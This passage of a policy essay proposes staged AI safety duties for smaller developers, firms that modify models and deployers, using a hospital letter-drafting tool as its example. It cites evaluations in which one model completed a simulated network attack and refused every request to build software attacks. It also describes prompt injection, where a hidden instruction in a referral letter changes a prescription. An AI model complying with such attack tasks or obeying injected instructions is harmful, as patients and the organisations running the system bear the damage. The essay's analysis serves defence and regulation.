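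Average scores can also understate the danger. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If every attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are also cheap, since AISI estimates that a full run of this test with GLM-5.2 costs about $46. Real networks have alarms and people who respond to them, so an attacker's odds would be lower.

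Two models with the same score may also differ in their safeguards. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building software attacks, and it refused none of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that a successor, GLM-5.3, was six or seven months behind in cyber ability in October 2026. GLM-5.3 still used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

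These lags all measure the age of closed models that open-weight models have now matched, so they can't show how long the next gap will last. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI said its figures did not predict when open-weight models would match them.

A regulator should therefore decide when to begin the second stage by testing other developers' models directly for the dangers. It can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on rented servers within about three weeks of its release.

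### Which duties suit which organisations

| Duty | Smaller developer | Firm that modifies a model | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | If its model is near a dangerous level | Only for what it changed | No, but it tests its own use |
| Security | Protects the weights of a dangerous closed model | The same, if it holds such weights | Limits what the system can read and do |
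| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a separate definition |
| Documentation | Full for dangerous models, brief for others | A supplement on its changes | A record of where it uses AI |
| Release control | If tests find a serious danger | If it adds a danger or removes safeguards | A supervisor can stop a harmful use |

Testing may be much cheaper for developers who come under the standards later. At $46 a run, ten runs of the simulated network attack would cost a smaller developer under $500. AISI has already done the expensive work of building the network and learning to interpret the results. A government could offer such a test to smaller developers almost free. Tests for biological weapons will stay expensive for longer if they need virologists and laboratory work.

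Anthropic proposes that frontier developers' security should be proportionate to the consequences of a theft, and would apply the same principle to outside evaluators with special access to a model. The principle would also work for smaller developers. A company with a dangerous closed model would need strong protection, while one whose model only drafts letters would need very little. A developer that has lawfully published its weights would no longer need to protect them from theft.

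Deployers have a different security problem. An attacker can take control of an AI system by hiding instructions in an email or document that it reads. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attack of this kind that CAISI tried, but purpose-built attacks succeeded against it sooner than against American closed models. The hospital can't fix that weakness in the model, but it can stop the letter-drafting tool from opening outside email or changing a prescription.

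Incident reporting is the easiest duty to extend, but "incident" needs a new definition. Anthropic's list for frontier developers covers stolen weights, catastrophic harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A hospital that uses AI might go decades without seeing any of these. It should report when an error by its AI system leads to a patient getting the wrong dose, and its regulator should pass the report to the developer, because other hospitals' systems may have the same fault.

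Release controls should depend on how dangerous a model is, and the case for them is strongest with open-weight models. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* calls for a power to pause a release when a model's abilities cross a threshold set in advance, partly because nobody can recall published weights. Current practice may be backwards, since The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review leaves out open models.

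Even a good law has limited reach, because the open-weight models closest behind the frontier mostly come from Chinese companies. Another country could forbid its firms to host or sell a dangerous model, but people could still download it from abroad. This is a serious objection to relying on a second stage alone, but it doesn't justify exempting domestic developers, since their models would add to the danger.

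### Relying on the developer's evaluation

A deployer can rely on the developer for what it has no means to test, and check only its own use. For the hospital this would take four steps:

1. Confirm that the developer's evaluation covers the exact version of the model inside the tool.
2. List what is different in the hospital, such as the patient records, the staff and the systems the tool can reach.
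3. Test those differences, for instance by comparing a sample of letters with the records.
4. Repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

If doctors check 300 letters and find no dangerous errors, the hospital can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of letters contain one. But if the hospital sends 20,000 letters a year, nearly 200 could still be dangerous, so a doctor should keep signing each one.

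The first step is difficult because developers change their models' weights almost weekly, as Dean Ball observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A report from last year might describe a model dozens of versions old. If the tool uses an open-weight model, the hosting company may also have introduced faults that the developer never saw.

Sometimes there is no evaluation to rely on. Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's cyber abilities or its safeguards. It said the model's coding ability lay between those of two recent Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. A hospital that trusts a developer's own report may be relying on marketing claims, so the developer's evaluation needs an independent check.

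An evaluation can also measure the wrong thing. CAISI switched off some of the safeguards on American models to find out the worst the models could do. That is the right way to measure danger, but the results are little help in predicting how the public version will handle a doctor's notes.

The most serious failure comes when each organisation tests only its own part of the product. The developer finds that the model is safe, the software firm finds that its fine-tuning works, and the hospital finds that the letters are accurate. Then somebody connects the tool to the pharmacy system, and a hidden instruction in a referral letter changes a prescription. The law should make one organisation responsible for testing the complete product, usually the firm that assembles it. The hospital should take over that duty if it connects the product to anything new.

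#### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. These duties cover the modification, so the firm can add to the original documentation instead of rewriting it. If the original model is in the AI Act's top tier, the firm also takes on that tier's duties.

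Suppose the forty-person software firm fine-tunes a 400-billion-parameter model, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, on 100 million tokens of medical text. The fine-tuning takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^8, or 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the compute used to train the original model and 50,000 times what the firm used. The firm would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

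This rule does a good job of leaving ordinary software firms alone. But it is based on how much compute a modification uses, and someone could strip a model's safeguards or train it on virology papers with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The rule would be better if it also required a firm to test any model it modified, however little compute that took, if the firm weakened the safeguards or trained the model on material from a listed dangerous field.

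### What should start each stage?

A fixed date is the simplest trigger and gives firms time to prepare, but setting one requires guessing how technology will develop. A date 18 months away may come nine months too late, as in the example above, or before the regulator has a working test.

Starting a stage when models reach a dangerous ability fits the purpose of the standards much better, but it depends on someone testing the models. A smaller developer that never tests its model will never report that it has reached that ability, and the regulator can't download a closed model to test it. The ability may also appear without warning, leaving firms no time to prepare.

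Standards for deployers can take effect when they use AI for specified purposes. A hospital's duties would begin when it first used AI in treating patients, while an office that used the same model to plan parties would have none. This approach requires no forecasting, but the list of uses will go out of date, and a loose definition can cover almost any business, as the Texas bill showed.

Waiting for evidence of harm avoids pointless costs and makes a new stage of standards easier to defend in a legislature. It works well for frequent harms, because a few hundred incident reports would soon show whether AI tools were causing dosing errors. Rare disasters are much less suited to this approach. If developers outside the standards create a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, a regulator that waits for proof has an 82 percent chance of seeing none for 20 years, and the first proof would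 be the catastrophe itself.

The last possible trigger is proof that enough qualified evaluators exist. There is a shortage now, and Anthropic concedes that there is no mature system of independent evaluation, though it would still require frontier developers to hire an evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. But evaluators have little reason to train staff for customers who may never come, so if the next stage can't begin until there are enough evaluators, neither the training nor the stage will start. Under ARI's plan for frontier developers, the government does the checking until good private firms emerge. The same approach would work for later stages, which could then begin despite a shortage.

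These triggers work better together. Each stage would start by default on a date set in law. The discovery of a dangerous ability at the frontier would bring that date forward for any developer close behind. The regulator could postpone a stage, or replace a duty with a narrower one, only if it published its evidence, a new date and what would protect the public until then.

Published reasons are a weak safeguard on their own. The SEC gave reasons for postponing the small companies' audit and still postponed it six times. The law should therefore let the regulator postpone each stage only once, by at most six months, and leave any longer delay to the legislature. A default can also extend a useless duty because nobody acts to stop it, so each test should expire after three years unless the regulator shows that the test has found something. If a test expired, the group it applied to would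 stay covered, and the regulator would have to propose a better test. A determined legislature could still cancel a stage, but its members would have to vote for that openly.

### A schedule for an invented country

Suppose a country has six frontier developers, 30 smaller developers whose models come fairly close to theirs, 500 firms that modify models for sale, and 8,000 organisations that use AI in sensitive work such as medicine, lending and power supply. Its AI regulator has the 40 examiners from the earlier example, who together can work 8,000 days a year.

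| Stage | Group | Duty | Trigger | Regulator's yearly work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 frontier developers | Outside testing, security, documentation, incident reports and release control | Month 0 | 600 days each: 3,600 |
| 2 | 30 smaller developers near the frontier | The tests that found dangers in stage 1; security and release control if they find any | Month 6, or 60 days after a frontier model shows a dangerous ability, if sooner | 60 days each: 1,800 |
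| 3 | 500 firms that modify models | A record of changes, and tests of what changed | Month 12 | One day each, plus ten days for a random 50: 1,000 |
| 4 | 8,000 deployers in sensitive work | Check the upstream evaluation and test their own use | Month 18, or first sensitive use if later | 100 joint inspections of six days: 600 |

The duty to report serious incidents would start in month 0 for everybody in the table. Deployers would report to the supervisors they already have. If one deployer in twenty reports an incident each year, the AI regulator would receive 400 reports. If each report takes a day to handle, the regulator's total work would reach 7,400 days once all four stages are running, leaving 600 days for emergencies.

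The smaller developers start in month 6 because they may soon be able to match what the frontier could do in month 0. If they are nine months behind, they start three months before they reach that point. If they are only three months behind, they start three months after it, unless the 60-day trigger brings them in sooner. Starting this early gives the regulator only six months to improve its tests. The regulator could reduce the risk of wasted effort by extending only the tests that had already found something.

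Deployers start last because a deployer such as the hospital can't check the developer's evaluation or the software firm's record of changes until both exist. Deployers can report incidents without anything from the companies upstream, so that requirement doesn't have to wait. Existing health and banking supervisors would do nearly all the inspections in the fourth stage, and the AI regulator would join some inspections to help with technical questions.

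The regulator can manage this only because the duties become lighter for each larger group. If it spent 600 days a year on each of the 8,536 organisations, it would need about 25,600 examiners. If the second stage covered 90 smaller developers close to the frontier instead of 30, the total would rise to 11,000 days, and the regulator would need 55 examiners. The legislature should link the budget to the number of organisations covered, or the regulator will have a ready reason to postpone.

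### Protection before a stage begins

Until standards reach smaller developers and deployers, people have to rely mainly on the courts and on the health and lending laws that already bind hospitals and banks. A hospital that pays damages for a wrong dose caused by AI software may be able to recover some of the money from the software firm. Supervisors can make these laws more effective at little cost by publishing how the laws apply to AI and by asking about AI tools in the inspections they already carry out.

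Liability does much less to deter a small developer from risking a disaster than a large one. Suppose a small developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year. But if the developer has only $5 million, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $5,000 a year. Fear of a lawsuit would justify spending only about $5,000 a year on prevention, even though the public would benefit from spending up to $1 million. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap if insurers could work out what to charge.

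Legislators should also be careful about giving legal protection to developers that comply. Anthropic and ARI both say that following federal standards should not by itself shield a company from claims under state law. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* instead proposes that developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government authorises, and in return be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. This might attract smaller developers long before any duty applied to them. But victims of misuse would lose their tort claims against certified developers while the certifiers were still unproven. It would be safer to test the certifiers first and offer the protection later, if at all.

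Some protections work no matter who built the model. Pilz and colleagues mention controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from making a pathogen even if an AI system had explained how. Software companies can use the best closed models to fix flaws before open-weight models can exploit them. These measures would also help against foreign developers and people who ignore the law, and they may eventually become the main defence. *The Closing Window* warns that if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible. Adding a fifth stage to the standards would not solve this problem, because it could not cover everyone who owned such a chip.

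### Deployers that should stay outside

Some people object to any plan that eventually extends standards to everyone. A hairdresser who uses a chatbot to answer booking requests has no model to test or weights to guard, and the worst likely result is a missed appointment. If two million businesses each spent two hours on even a one-page form, they would waste four million hours.

The objection is right about most deployers, and about frontier-style duties it is right for all of them. Ball lists seven safeguards for frontier AI, including checking training data for security problems, research on controlling models, and giving the government models to test before release. He argues that only a frontier developer could take the main responsibility for any of them. He also thinks later rules might be broader or much lighter than the first, because AI will change what governments can do. That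 uncertainty is a good reason to let tests expire, but the law should still include the later stages, since a legislature can cancel a stage more easily than it can create one in an emergency.

A law should name the organisations it will never cover as clearly as those it will. The exemption should depend on what an organisation does with AI. A furniture chain with 10,000 staff that uses AI only to write product descriptions could remain exempt permanently. Even a clinic with two doctors should have to check the letters it drafts with AI, because a wrong dose in one can kill a patient.

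An organisation can also change roles. If the hospital downloads an open-weight model, trains it on its own records and shares the result with twenty other hospitals, it should take on the duties of firms that modify models. The same rule would apply to the hairdresser, though that case is unlikely.
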